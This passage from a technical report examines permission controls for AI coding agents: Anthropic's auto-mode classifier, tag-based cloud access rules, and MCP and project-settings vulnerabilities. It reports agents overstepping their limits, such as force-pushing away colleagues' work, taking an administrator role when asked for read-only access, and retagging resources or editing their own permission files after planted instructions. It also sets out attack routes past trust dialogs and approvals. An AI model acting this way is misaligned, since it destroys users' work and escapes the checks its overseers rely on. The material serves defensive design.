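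The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is also the least certain figure, because it comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases. (The 6.6% for the quick check doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 9% to 30%. For the synthetic attempts, where the sample is much larger, the same method gives a range of about 4% to 7%.

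These ranges account only for chance. The 52 cases leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch. Anthropic also used this set to tune the quick check and choose the classifier's inputs, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new cases. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5, so the current rate may be different.

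The 17% is a share of dangerous actions, not of everything the agent does. Working out how often a user would suffer one requires knowing how often the agent attempts them, and Anthropic doesn't give that figure.

In an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote requests that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, a much worse result than Anthropic's own. The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of task they chose. We can learn little from this about ordinary use, but it shows how heavily auto mode depends on users being specific. When Anthropic launched the feature, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* listed unclear intent among the situations in which the classifier may allow something risky.

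### Consent to a goal and consent to an action

Anthropic found that in most cases where an overeager action got through, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a command that would delete something or overwrite a branch's history, but had wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

For example, a user says "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes that a developer proposes adding to a project. The agent decides that the tidiest way is to rewrite the branch and force-push it, which may destroy a colleague's work. The classifier counts the user's request as approval because a force push would help produce a clean pull request. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

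Anthropic instructs the classifier to distinguish consent to a goal from consent to a specific action. Consent to a goal leaves the means open, but the person giving it usually expects ordinary ones. Someone who names the action has had a chance to think about what it does. So "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because the user also has to name the branch.

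A message that meets this standard is close to a grant for a named resource. It comes from someone who presumably has authority, states the action and the target, and normally covers one use. Unlike such a grant, the message exists only in the conversation, and a model has to decide each time whether it matches the command. Anthropic says it tried to correct the misjudgements by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

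Prohibitions have the same weakness. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the condition, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that the review has happened. But the classifier finds that sentence by rereading the conversation at every check, and the sentence can disappear when Claude Code condenses older messages in a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed deny rule when a limit has to hold.

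Consent is even harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. The second agent's instructions come from the first agent but appear where the user's words normally would, so every task looks fully authorized. The read-only limit in Surapani and colleagues' invoice example was lost this way. Claude Code checks the task before handing it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote, and reviews the second agent's work when it finishes. If that review finds a problem, Claude Code attaches a warning to the report, because the actions have already happened.

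### People and the classifier on the same commands

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

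Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. This drop is better evidence of approval fatigue than the acceptance rate.

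Chance can't explain a gap that wide, but the study's design may have enlarged it. The testers had little to lose in an environment that wasn't theirs, and developers would probably read a command more carefully if it targeted their own database. The classifier also had a fairly easy task, because the commands were clearly dangerous and it is good at recognizing danger. The inserted commands probably had little to do with what the testers had asked for, so there was no loosely related request that the classifier could misread as consent. Anthropic doesn't report how many ordinary commands the testers and the classifier each wrongly refused, or how many different dangerous commands the study used.

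Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least about as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

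Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested instructions planted in material the agent reads, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's recent models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks turned off, such attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of that result comes from the models' own resistance. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, or from testers it paid.

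Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes production changes themselves. The testers' results suggest keeping such checks rare, since people caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts. An administrator can do this by writing ask rules for a few production commands, because auto mode still stops to ask about those and leaves the rest to the classifier.

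## Resource tags in cloud access policies

Auto mode's classifier can't determine who owns a job on a cluster, but a cloud provider can check a resource's tags whenever a request arrives, because it stores them with the resource. The agent can't change the result of that check by arguing.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, makes these checks in a system called Identity and Access Management (IAM). An agent on AWS usually runs under a role, which is an identity with its own permissions. An administrator can tag both the role and the resources, then write a rule that compares their tags.

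### A rule that compares two tags

The policy below lets an agent stop a virtual machine if the agent's role and the machine have the same `project` tag. It is a corrected version of an example in AWS's *Using tags in IAM permission policies*.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:StopInstances",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:123456789012:instance/*",
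    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "aws:ResourceTag/project": "${aws:PrincipalTag/project}"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The `Action` line names one operation in EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. The `Resource` line covers every machine in one account, and the condition narrows that by tag. On each request, AWS compares the machine's `project` tag with the `project` tag on the principal, its term for the user or role making the request, and allows the request only if the values are equal. A role tagged `project=orders` can stop a machine tagged `project=orders`, but not one tagged `project=billing`. If the machine has no `project` tag, the comparison fails and the agent can't stop it, because IAM denies any request that no policy allows.

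The policy doesn't mention orders or billing, so an administrator can attach the same text to every agent's role. It also limits the agent to one operation, which Railway's tokens couldn't do.

AWS's *IAM tutorial* describes a company that lets employees store a new secret (a password or key) only if they give it the same project, team and cost-centre tags as their own role. The same rule would suit agents well. An agent that sets up a temporary database for a test would have to tag it for its own project, and could then delete it afterwards without anyone editing a policy. An agent may create and discard dozens of resources during one task. An administrator who had to write a grant for each would probably soon write a very broad one instead, as some Railway customers did with tokens.

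### What tags save

In AWS's older approach, each policy lists the resources it covers, and someone has to update the list whenever a team adds a resource. AWS's *Define permissions based on attributes with ABAC authorization* argues that tags remove this work. The existing policy covers a new resource as soon as it has the right tag, and a new project needs only a role with a new tag value.

Suppose a company has 20 projects, each with 25 resources and two agents, and every agent needs access to all the resources in its own project. Individual access would take 20 × 25 × 2 = 1,000 grants. With tags, the company needs one rule and 540 tag values, one for each of its 500 resources and 40 agents.

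| Task | Individual grants | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Set up all 20 projects | Write 1,000 | Write one rule and 540 values |
| Add a resource to a project | Write 2 | Write 1 value |
| Add an agent to a project | Write 25 | Write 1 value |
| Move an agent to another project | Delete 25 and write 25 | Change 1 value |

Tags can reduce the administrator's initial work, depending on how many agents share each resource. A project with *r* resources and *a* agents needs *r* × *a* separate grants or *r* + *a* tag values. With 25 resources and one agent, tags take slightly more work (26 values against 25 grants), but with ten agents they take far less (35 against 250). Most of the benefit comes later, when people and agents add resources every day without having to ask an administrator for access. Software that stores a relation between each resource and its project can save about as much work, so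 these figures are stronger evidence against separate grants for every agent and resource than for tags.

A tag in IAM can also hold only one value. In AWS's tutorial, an engineer works on several projects, so the administrator has to write her a separate policy that names the roles she may use. A company-wide backup agent would also need a policy like this. Most companies that use tags will therefore still have some individual grants.

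### Tags on an agent's tools

Redpanda, best known for data-streaming software, also sells a system for running AI agents and controlling what they can access. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* describes the system's rules, which are written in Cedar, a policy language. The system denies a request unless a `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. The rule below adapts one of Redpanda's examples to apply to an agent.

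```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-bot",
  action == Action::"McpServerTool.call",
  resource is McpServerTool
) when {
  resource.hasTag("project") &&
  resource.getTag("project") == "orders"
};
```

This policy lets `invoice-bot` call any tool on any MCP server tagged `project=orders`. Redpanda requires the `hasTag` check because reading a tag that doesn't exist causes an error. In a `forbid` rule, that error would block every untagged resource.

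Unlike the AWS policy, this rule names the agent and uses only the resource's tag. Agents and users in Redpanda's system have no attributes of their own, except that users can belong to groups. The company with 20 projects would therefore need a rule for each of its 40 agents instead of one rule for all of them. However, nobody can widen an agent's access by changing a tag on the agent.

A tool takes its tags from its server and can't have its own. If the orders server offers one tool for reading orders and another for deleting them, `invoice-bot` is allowed to call both. To allow only reading, an administrator has to add a `forbid` rule that names the delete tool.

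Omitting the resource type and the action from a `permit` that tests a tag makes the rule much broader. According to Redpanda, it then also covers creating credentials for agents with that tag and changing their kill switches, the controls for shutting them down. If the rule gives an agent these permissions, a built-in policy limits the damage by forbidding every agent to create or revoke credentials, including its own, or to release itself or another agent from a kill switch, whatever other rules permit.

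### One wrong tag

Suppose someone tags a billing database `project=orders` by mistake. The two billing agents lose access, which people will soon notice because the agents' work stops. The two orders agents also gain access, and that may go unnoticed for months. A mistaken individual grant would have let in only one agent. A wrong tag on an agent is worse, because the agent loses access to its own project's 25 resources and gains access to another project's 25. A misspelled value such as `bililng` matches nothing, so it only locks agents out.

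The effect of a missing tag depends on whether the rule allows or forbids access. Under the AWS policy above, no agent can access an untagged machine. But one of Redpanda's examples forbids contractors to read the settings of any agent tagged `env=prod`. If someone forgets to tag a production agent, the rule doesn't apply, and contractors can read its settings if their other permissions allow it. Claude Code's default rule about "prod" in a host's name fails in the same way when a production host's name doesn't contain the word. Another of Redpanda's examples avoids this problem by forbidding everyone to read an agent's settings unless the agent is tagged `classification=public`, so access is refused if someone forgets the tag.

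Tags can also contradict each other. AWS warns that a machine may have both `stack=production` and `Stack=test`, because some services treat `stack` and `Stack` as different keys. Access policies ignore capitalization in keys, so a condition on `stack` matches one of the two tags but not both.

Companies can look for such errors with tag policies, which check tags against a standard the company sets. But AWS's *Best practices for using tag policies* notes that resources that have never had tags don't show up as noncompliant. An error rate taken from these reports is therefore a minimum, and the true rate could be much higher.

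### Whoever can write the tag

An agent can reach every resource whose tag matches its own. It can also reach every resource whose tag it can change, because it can set that tag to its own value and then make the request it wanted to make. For an agent *a* and resources *r*:

reach(*a*) = {*r* : tag(*r*) = tag(*a*)} ∪ {*r* : *a* can change tag(*r*)}

An ordinary agent in the example company can access 25 resources. If it can also change the tags on all 500, it can give itself access to all of them, even though nobody has edited the access rule and AWS applies it correctly. An agent that can change the tag on its own role can also reach all 500, 25 at a time, by setting that tag to each project's value in turn.

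Anyone who can write the tag therefore controls access, including people who may not think of tags as permissions. Companies also use tags to divide up their cloud bills, so an accountant who corrects a project tag to charge a cost to the right budget could also give two agents access to a database.

This risk can arise as soon as a company starts using old tags for a new purpose. In November 2025, AWS let customers base access to S3 storage buckets on tags that many had used only for cost reports. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports attribute-based access control* (2025) advertised that customers could grant access just by adding or modifying a tag. The feature is off until a customer enables it for a bucket, and AWS's *Enabling ABAC in general purpose buckets* recommends auditing existing policies first.

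An agent could retag a resource out of the kind of overeagerness seen in Anthropic's log, even without hostile instructions. If an agent is refused access because a tag doesn't match, and it has permission to edit tags, it can change the tag with one request, which looks like correcting a clerical error.

### Protecting the tags

The simplest protection is to deny an agent permission to edit tags. AWS's *How do I create an IAM policy to control access to EC2* does this by explicitly denying the creation and deletion of tags on EC2 resources. However, AWS requires the same permission to tag a resource while creating it. The agent therefore can't create a machine that it can control, because control requires a project tag.

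A narrower defence lets the agent set tags but checks the values. In *Introduction to AWS Attribute-Based Access Control*, deGraaf (2023) describes two conditions for an agent or user that creates and tags message channels. One compares the agent's project with the tag already on the channel, which stops the agent from taking over any other project's channel by retagging it. The other compares the agent's project with the tag in the request, which stops the agent from reassigning its own channels to another project. Without this second check, an attacker who controls two identities could more easily pass resources from one to the other.

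Policies like these are easy to get wrong. deGraaf found several examples in AWS's documentation that left out the first condition. Another example, on the page with the virtual-machine policy, never checks who the current owner is, so a user can put their own name in the `Owner` tag of any access policy in the account. The virtual-machine policy itself is too restrictive. Its resource address names IAM where it should name EC2, so it would match no machine. An administrator would discover that mistake the first time someone tried to stop a machine. The missing condition is harder to notice because the policy still allows everything it should.

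Redpanda's system has a similar problem because it checks the tags a resource will have after an update. A rule that forbids updates to agents tagged `env=prod` therefore does not apply to an update that removes the tag. Taken literally, the same principle means that a rule permitting updates to servers tagged `project=orders` also permits an update that adds this tag to a billing server. Redpanda's `changed_tags` field lists the tags an update would alter, so administrators can forbid changes to particular tags. The field exists only for updates, so tags set at creation need a separate rule.

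A new agent in Redpanda's system can't change any tags, because it starts with almost no permissions. But the ready-made Standard permission set includes full management of MCP servers, and the built-in limits on agents don't cover tags. An administrator who gives an agent this set should also block it from changing the tags that control access.

For AWS, deGraaf describes a way to allow tagging only during creation, using the EC2 condition `ec2:CreateAction`. But EC2 counts its ordinary tagging operation as a creation action, so a wildcard in the condition still lets the agent retag existing machines.

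### Separate tag administrators

A larger company can reserve access tags for a few administrators. AWS supports this with service control policies, which set limits on every account in an organization. AWS's *Example SCPs for tagging resources* includes a policy that prevents anyone except one named administrator role from changing tags on an EC2 resource unless the resource's `access-project` tag matches their own. The ban applies even to a user with full administrator rights, because an explicit denial overrides any permission. AWS cautions that the example is only part of a solution and needs testing before use.

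A ban is necessary here because AWS combines the permissions from all of a user's policies. According to AWS's tutorial, the tag-matching rule doesn't restrict a user who also has a policy granting full administrative access. Without auto mode, the rule wouldn't have restricted the agent that chose an administrator's role when asked for read-only access to billing.

Google Cloud separates two functions that AWS combines in one tag. Its labels are for organizing resources and dividing up bills, and can't be used in access rules. Its tags are objects with their own access controls, and attaching one requires permission on both the tag and the resource. An accountant who corrects a label therefore changes a cost report without changing anyone's access. This is a better default because people can use labels without learning which ones affect security. However, the separation offers no protection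 if an administrator also gives an agent permission to attach the access tags.

### Places where tags don't work

Tag conditions work only where the service supports them. AWS's table of support by service lists Route 53, which manages internet domains, as having no support, and AgentCore, which runs agents, as having partial support. A company that wanted to keep an agent away from its live domains in Route 53 would need another method, such as naming the allowed domains in the policy.

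The table isn't always current. It still shows no support for S3 Tables, a storage service for tabular data, although AWS announced that support in November 2025 (*Amazon S3 now supports tags on S3 Tables*). Support is improving, though. In 2023, deGraaf listed AWS's DynamoDB database service as unsupported, and the table now shows full support.

A tag condition that the service doesn't support has the same effect as a missing tag. If a policy allows an action only when the tags match, the condition fails and the agent is refused, but if a policy forbids an action on anything tagged `env=prod`, the condition never matches and the action isn't blocked. deGraaf gives the example of S3 objects, which in 2023 had their own names for tag conditions, so a ban written with the usual names would have looked correct but had no effect.

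An agent on AWS can also gain access by starting a program and giving it a role to run under, if the agent has permission to pass that role. AWS warns customers not to control this permission with tags on the role, because the results aren't reliable. If the orders agent can pass the billing project's role to a program it has written, the program can reach billing's 25 resources even though the tags are correct. None of the protections above would stop this, because the agent hasn't changed any tags. The administrator has to name the roles that each agent may pass.

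deGraaf concludes that a company building a new application is usually better off with a separate AWS account for each application and each stage, such as testing or production. If each of the 20 projects had its own account, an agent that could retag everything in its account would still reach only 25 resources, unless someone gave it access to another account. Tags then make most sense for a large account that already holds many projects and would be expensive to split up.

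### Attributes that the model supplies

Even when every tag is correct, a rule that only checks whether the agent and the resource belong to the same project may permit more than a task needs. If a developer asks an agent in the orders project to delete the old test database, the rule would also let it delete `orders-prod`. Adding a condition on the `env` tag protects production, but the agent could still delete the wrong test database. Surapani and colleagues note that in the main cloud systems, an agent's credential doesn't record which user's task justifies a request.

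One remedy would be to treat the request's purpose as another attribute, along with facts such as the data's sensitivity or whether an untrusted document prompted the action. Surapani and colleagues object that the software around an agent often can't supply these facts reliably. The rule then either blocks too many requests or depends on the judgement of the model it is meant to control.

A rule might let a support agent read a customer's payment record if the purpose is a refund. Someone or something has to fill in that purpose. If the model does it after reading the conversation, an email that convinces the model it is handling a refund will also satisfy the rule, and the policy engine won't catch the mistake. If the rule accepts a purpose only from a trusted source and there isn't one, the agent can't handle refunds.

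The objection applies to attributes like these, but not to a project tag that an administrator sets and the agent can't change. It can also be answered for some purposes. AWS lets a company's sign-in system attach session tags to an identity when a session starts. Helpdesk software could set the purpose to "refund" because a refund ticket is open, before the model reads any messages. The decision would then depend on whether the ticket is genuine, which people and ordinary software can check. Each session tag holds only one value, so an agent that moved from a refund to a change of address would need a new session.

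Sensitivity tags are harder to assign because agents produce new data. When an agent summarizes confidential records, someone has to decide whether the summary is confidential. If the agent can tag the summary as public, it can release the contents to everyone who may read public files. Software could instead give the summary the strictest tag of any record the agent had read. That takes the decision away from the agent, but harmless summaries would also stay restricted until a person released them.

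Some attributes that come from outside the model also stop describing a person when an agent acts for that person. Redpanda lets administrators restrict access by network address, for example to the company's offices. When an agent makes a request for a user, the request comes from an address in Redpanda's environment, so a rule that accepts only office addresses blocks it. If the administrator adds the environment's addresses to the list, the agent's requests get through, but the rule no longer checks where the user is.

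## Project settings and tool descriptions that an agent's software trusts

A cloud provider keeps tags in its own records, where an administrator can limit who edits them. But coding agents take some of their permissions from files inside the project they work on, so anyone who can edit the project, including a stranger who published it, may be able to change what the agent can do on the computer of every developer who opens it.

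Teams keep settings files in the project so that a developer who clones it (downloads a copy with its history) gets the same tools and rules as everyone else. But developers tend to regard these files as background information and rarely review them as closely as code, according to *Caught in the Hook*, a report from the security company Check Point (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026).

### What a project can bring with it

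Claude Code reads two main settings files from a project. The first, `.claude/settings.json`, can hold permission rules, environment variables (named values that programs read when they run) and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points, such as the start of a session). The second, `.mcp.json`, lists MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to the agent. The entry for a local server contains the command that starts it, so using the server runs a command that somebody wrote into the project.

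When a developer starts an interactive session in an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code shows a workspace trust dialog asking whether to trust the folder. Anthropic's current documentation treats each kind of setting separately.

| Setting in the project | What it can do | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deny and ask rules | Block actions or add prompts | Immediately |
| Allow rules and extra folders | Remove prompts and open files elsewhere | After the user trusts the folder |
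| Hooks | Run commands automatically | After the user trusts the folder |
| MCP servers | Start programs and offer tools | After an approval of their own |

Deny and ask rules need no trust because they can only restrict the agent, like the prohibitions in CLAUDE.md. Auto mode is stricter about one kind of permission, a project's list of trusted places, which it ignores entirely.

### Approving a name and approving its content

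Cursor, the tool that PocketOS's agent ran in, also reads MCP servers from the project. In 2025 it asked the developer to approve each server once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor attached the approval to the name of the entry. If someone later changed the command under that name, Cursor ran the new command without asking, and ran it again every time the developer opened the project. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.)

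Suppose a project has an entry called `sample-data`, whose command starts a program that generates fake customers for testing. A developer reads the command and approves it. A month later, somebody replaces the command with one that copies passwords. When the developer downloads the latest changes, Cursor runs the new command because `sample-data` is already approved, even though the developer agreed only to the old command. The new command runs with the developer's access to source code and cloud accounts.

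The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. According to the record, an attacker must be able to change a branch the developer is using or write files on the developer's machine. The most likely attacker is therefore a colleague or someone who has taken over a colleague's account. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in August 2025.

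Cursor released version 1.3 thirteen days after Check Point reported the problem. The release notes didn't mention the problem, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, brought up a new prompt.

Software can tie approval to content by storing a hash, a short value computed from the whole text. Changing a single character almost always changes the hash, so the software can tell that the entry has changed since the developer approved it. Comparing the old and new text directly would also work, and either method would explain what Check Point saw in version 1.3.

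| What changes after approval | If approval covers the name | If approval covers a hash of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| The command | The new command runs | The developer gets a new prompt |
| A space in the entry | The command runs | The developer gets a new prompt |
| A script that the command starts | The new script runs | The new script runs |
| The software at a remote server's address | The agent uses the new software | The agent uses the new software |

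Approving a hash fixes the flaw that Check Point found, but the hash covers only the entry. As the last two rows show, the entry may simply point to the program that does the work. A team can extend the protection by also hashing the script or by naming an exact version of a software package. Neither works for a remote server, because its owner can replace the software without changing anything on the developer's machine.

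Content approval also creates more prompts, including some for changes as trivial as an added space. People who see many of those will stop reading them, as Claude Code's users did with permission requests. Software could avoid prompts about spacing by hashing only the entry's values.

### Settings that took effect before the user answered

Claude Code had a related flaw, CVE-2025-59536, that let a project run a command before the user could answer the trust dialog. Donenfeld and Vanunu saw this happen when they opened a test project whose settings approved the project's own MCP servers in advance.

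MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) describes the fault more broadly, as code in a project running before the user has accepted the dialog. It rates the severity at 8.7, but on a newer version of the scale, so the score isn't directly comparable with Cursor's. A victim only had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, whereas the Cursor attack needed an earlier approval. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 1.0.111 by making the servers wait for the user's approval, whatever the project's settings contained.

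Check Point had already reported a problem with hooks. The hook correctly ran only after the user accepted the dialog, but the dialog was misleading. It asked whether the user trusted the files in the folder. As GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) explains, it didn't make clear that accepting would let Claude Code run those files without further confirmation. Users who thought they were only letting an agent read a project had also let the project's hooks run programs. Anthropic rewrote the warning, which was a reasonable fix but helps only people who read it.

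A third flaw exposed the user's API key, which authorizes use of Claude billed to the user's account. A project could set the address where Claude Code sent its requests, and Claude Code began sending requests containing the key before the user had answered the dialog. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key could also give access to files that teammates had stored in the same workspace. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code so that it sends no requests until the user has answered.

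Two more flaws followed in 2026. According to OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026), Claude Code read its permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. Intruder, a security company that catalogues vulnerabilities, reports that versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 used a path supplied in the project to decide whether a folder was already trusted, without checking that the path was genuine.

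In all of these five cases except the hooks flaw, Claude Code used a value from the project before it had established whether to trust the project. Fixing each case separately evidently didn't prevent the next one. A sounder design would establish whether to trust the project using only information from outside it, and then read the project's settings.

Anthropic now follows that order quite strictly for one file, `.claude/settings.local.json`. This file normally holds a developer's private settings, but a project's author can also include a file with that name. Claude Code uses git to check whether the file is part of the project's shared history. In most folders it doesn't run even that check until the user has trusted the folder, presumably because running git in an unfamiliar folder can trigger commands stored there.

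### Agents that edit their own settings

If the agent can write the settings, an attack doesn't require a hostile project. SecurityWeek reports a second Cursor flaw from 2025, CVE-2025-54135, in which Cursor didn't ask for approval before its agent created an MCP settings file. Hostile text in something the agent read could lead it to add a server, and adding the server ran a command.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's GitHub, had much the same design fault (CVE-2025-53773). Its agent could edit project files without the user's approval, including the project's editor settings file, where one setting turned off confirmation for the agent's tools. An attacker could therefore plant text in a web page or source file that caused the agent to turn off confirmation and then run commands that would otherwise have needed approval. Microsoft released a fix in August 2025.

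The agent in these cases had permission to edit a project, which developers routinely give, and one of the files it could edit set its other permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's example of this problem is O'Hara, who may lack access to a file but be able to change the rule that controls access to it. The remedy is to require a person's approval for any edit to a file that sets the agent's permissions. Claude Code protects its own settings and also checks where a path leads, so in auto mode a harmless-looking link to a protected file doesn't bypass the protection.

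According to the forum thread *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*, Cursor's editor has one list of commands that run without a prompt in all of a user's projects, and it doesn't read such a list from the project. A stranger's project therefore can't add commands to the list, but a user who gets tired of approving a command in one project can only approve it everywhere. Cursor's command-line program does accept a list of permissions that a team has stored in the project.

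### What trusting a folder covers today

In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported in *TrustFall* that four command-line agents (Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI) started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted its folder. *TrustFall* also criticizes Anthropic for removing a warning about MCP servers from Claude Code's trust dialog. Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for these servers, which seems to address the criticism.

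Anthropic says that Claude Code ignores server approvals in a project's shared settings until the user trusts the folder. If the project's author has approved the project's servers in those settings, trusting the folder may be enough to start them. This is consistent with the fix for CVE-2025-59536, since nothing runs before the user answers, but the user has to understand that "trust this folder" can include "start these programs".

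Trust also persists after the project changes. Claude Code records it for the repository's root folder, and it then covers nearly everything inside. If a colleague adds an allow rule next month, the folder will still count as trusted, so the rule would apparently take effect without the user being asked again. Cursor's approval by name has the same weakness, except that in Claude Code the user approves a folder rather than a name. Asking again after every change would be tiresome in a busy project, but less so if the software asked only when a change added an allow rule, a hook or a server, because most commits touch none of these.

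Nobody is there to answer a dialog when an agent runs unattended, for example in a system that tests each proposed change to a project. In these runs, Claude Code does not apply the allow rules of a project that nobody has trusted, such as a rule that lets the agent run the tests. Oddly, it still runs the commands that launch the project's MCP servers, without asking. Adversa AI therefore describes the attack on such systems as needing no keypress.

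Anthropic advises people who run Claude Code this way on somebody else's project to decide first what the project may run. They can exclude its settings or block particular servers by name. Turning hooks off in their own settings isn't enough, because the project's settings take precedence and can turn them on again. To make sure hooks stay off, the user has to set that option for the specific run.

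Claude Code also tries to keep credentials away from servers specified in a project's settings. If an entry in `.mcp.json` would send the value of a variable such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` to a remote server, Claude Code sends an empty value instead. It identifies these variables by checking their names against a list, so it still sends the value of a variable called `API_KEY`, which isn't on the list. Claude Code sends unlisted variables by default because many legitimate servers need a key of their own, but this leaves an important credential unprotected if a developer stores it under an ordinary name.

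### Tools that describe themselves

Once a server is running, it sends the agent's software a description of what its tools do. MCP lets the server give each tool annotations, which are short, standard statements about the tool's behaviour. The specification's November 2025 revision, since followed by a newer one in July 2026, defines four true-or-false annotations.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Value if the server leaves it out |
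|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems, such as the web | True |

The second and third annotations matter only for tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are cautious, so software that follows them assumes that a tool without annotations can change and destroy things, do more damage if repeated, and reach outside systems. Forgetting an annotation therefore causes some unnecessary prompts for the user, much as a missing project tag locks an agent out under the AWS policy.

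Client software, the program that connects an agent to servers, can use these hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. According to Microsoft's 2025 guide for developers, Visual Studio Code doesn't ask before it runs a tool marked read-only. ChatGPT treats any tool without that mark as one that writes, according to OpenAI's 2025 guide to ChatGPT's developer mode. Skipping confirmation for read-only tools spares users many interruptions, since an agent may search and read dozens of times before it changes anything.

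Suppose an accounting server offers a tool called `find_invoice`, correctly marked read-only. A developer at the accounting company later changes the tool so that when a search finds an overdue invoice, it sets the invoice's status to "in collection", which starts a series of letters demanding payment from the customer. The developer forgets to update the annotation. When a user asks an agent which invoices are still unpaid, the client runs the search without asking for approval because the tool is still marked read-only, and the search sends the customers with overdue invoices to debt collection.

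An approval prompt might not have stopped the change, because it would have shown a request to run `find_invoice`, which most people would approve. A credential that could only read invoices would have stopped it, because the accounting service would have rejected the status update regardless of the tool's name or annotation.

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This protects against a hostile server that marks a dangerous tool as safe, provided the client can tell which servers to trust. It doesn't help when an honest developer annotates a tool incorrectly, as happened with `find_invoice`.

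As with deny rules, a client can safely follow an annotation that adds restrictions, whoever wrote it. In Claude Code, for example, a server can put the `requiresUserInteraction` annotation on a tool that should always involve the user. Claude Code then prompts the user even if a hook automatically approves the call. A false read-only annotation is more dangerous because it removes a check.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often annotations are wrong. To produce one, a researcher would have to go beyond reading the annotations, run each tool against a test account, and compare the account before and after. Even that could miss a change that happens only with certain data, such as overdue invoices. Without an error rate, a client's developers can't weigh the prompts that trusting annotations avoids against the unwanted changes it lets through.

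Tool names have the same problem as annotations, because the server chooses them too. A Claude Code user can write a rule that allows all GitHub server tools whose names begin with `get_`. The rule is convenient and usually right, but MCP doesn't prevent a tool with such a name from writing data. Servers can also change their list of tools while connected, and Claude Code then fetches the new list automatically. The rule would cover any tool added mid-session whose name begins with `get_`.

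A project can also define a server with the same name as one the user has set up for all projects, in which case Claude Code uses the project's version. Permission rules identify servers by name, so the user's rule for their own server would then apply to the project's. Claude Code does warn about the conflict in its list of servers, and in an interactive session the project's server normally needs approval first.

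### Signed descriptions

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a proposed addition to MCP, would make tool descriptions harder to fake or change unnoticed. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, providers would sign and version their tool definitions and declare the permissions each tool needs.

The provider digitally signs the definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the text since. The version number lets the client detect when the provider replaces the definition. The client can then show the user what has changed and request new approval.

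This would stop a stranger from passing off a tool as the accounting company's own `find_invoice`. It would also reveal a change to the tool's description or declared permissions during a session. A hash stored by the client can detect the change too, but it can't show who made it, while a signature lets a user tell whether the change came from the accounting company or somebody else.

However, a client that accepts every new version with a valid signature would repeat Cursor's flaw. Approval would be tied to a provider's key instead of an entry's name, and the content could still change without new approval. Users would see fewer prompts, but their safety would depend on the provider never making a mistake or losing control of the key. Asking users again only when a new version requests more permissions would be a sensible compromise, as long as the declared permissions are accurate.

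ETDI can't ensure that a tool's definition is accurate. The accounting company could sign the definition of `find_invoice` with its false read-only mark, and every client would correctly confirm that the company had written it. The company could also change the program on its server without changing the definition or its version, and the old signature would remain valid. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins forwarding data while its name and inputs stay the same. That tool would pass this check if its definition also stayed the same.

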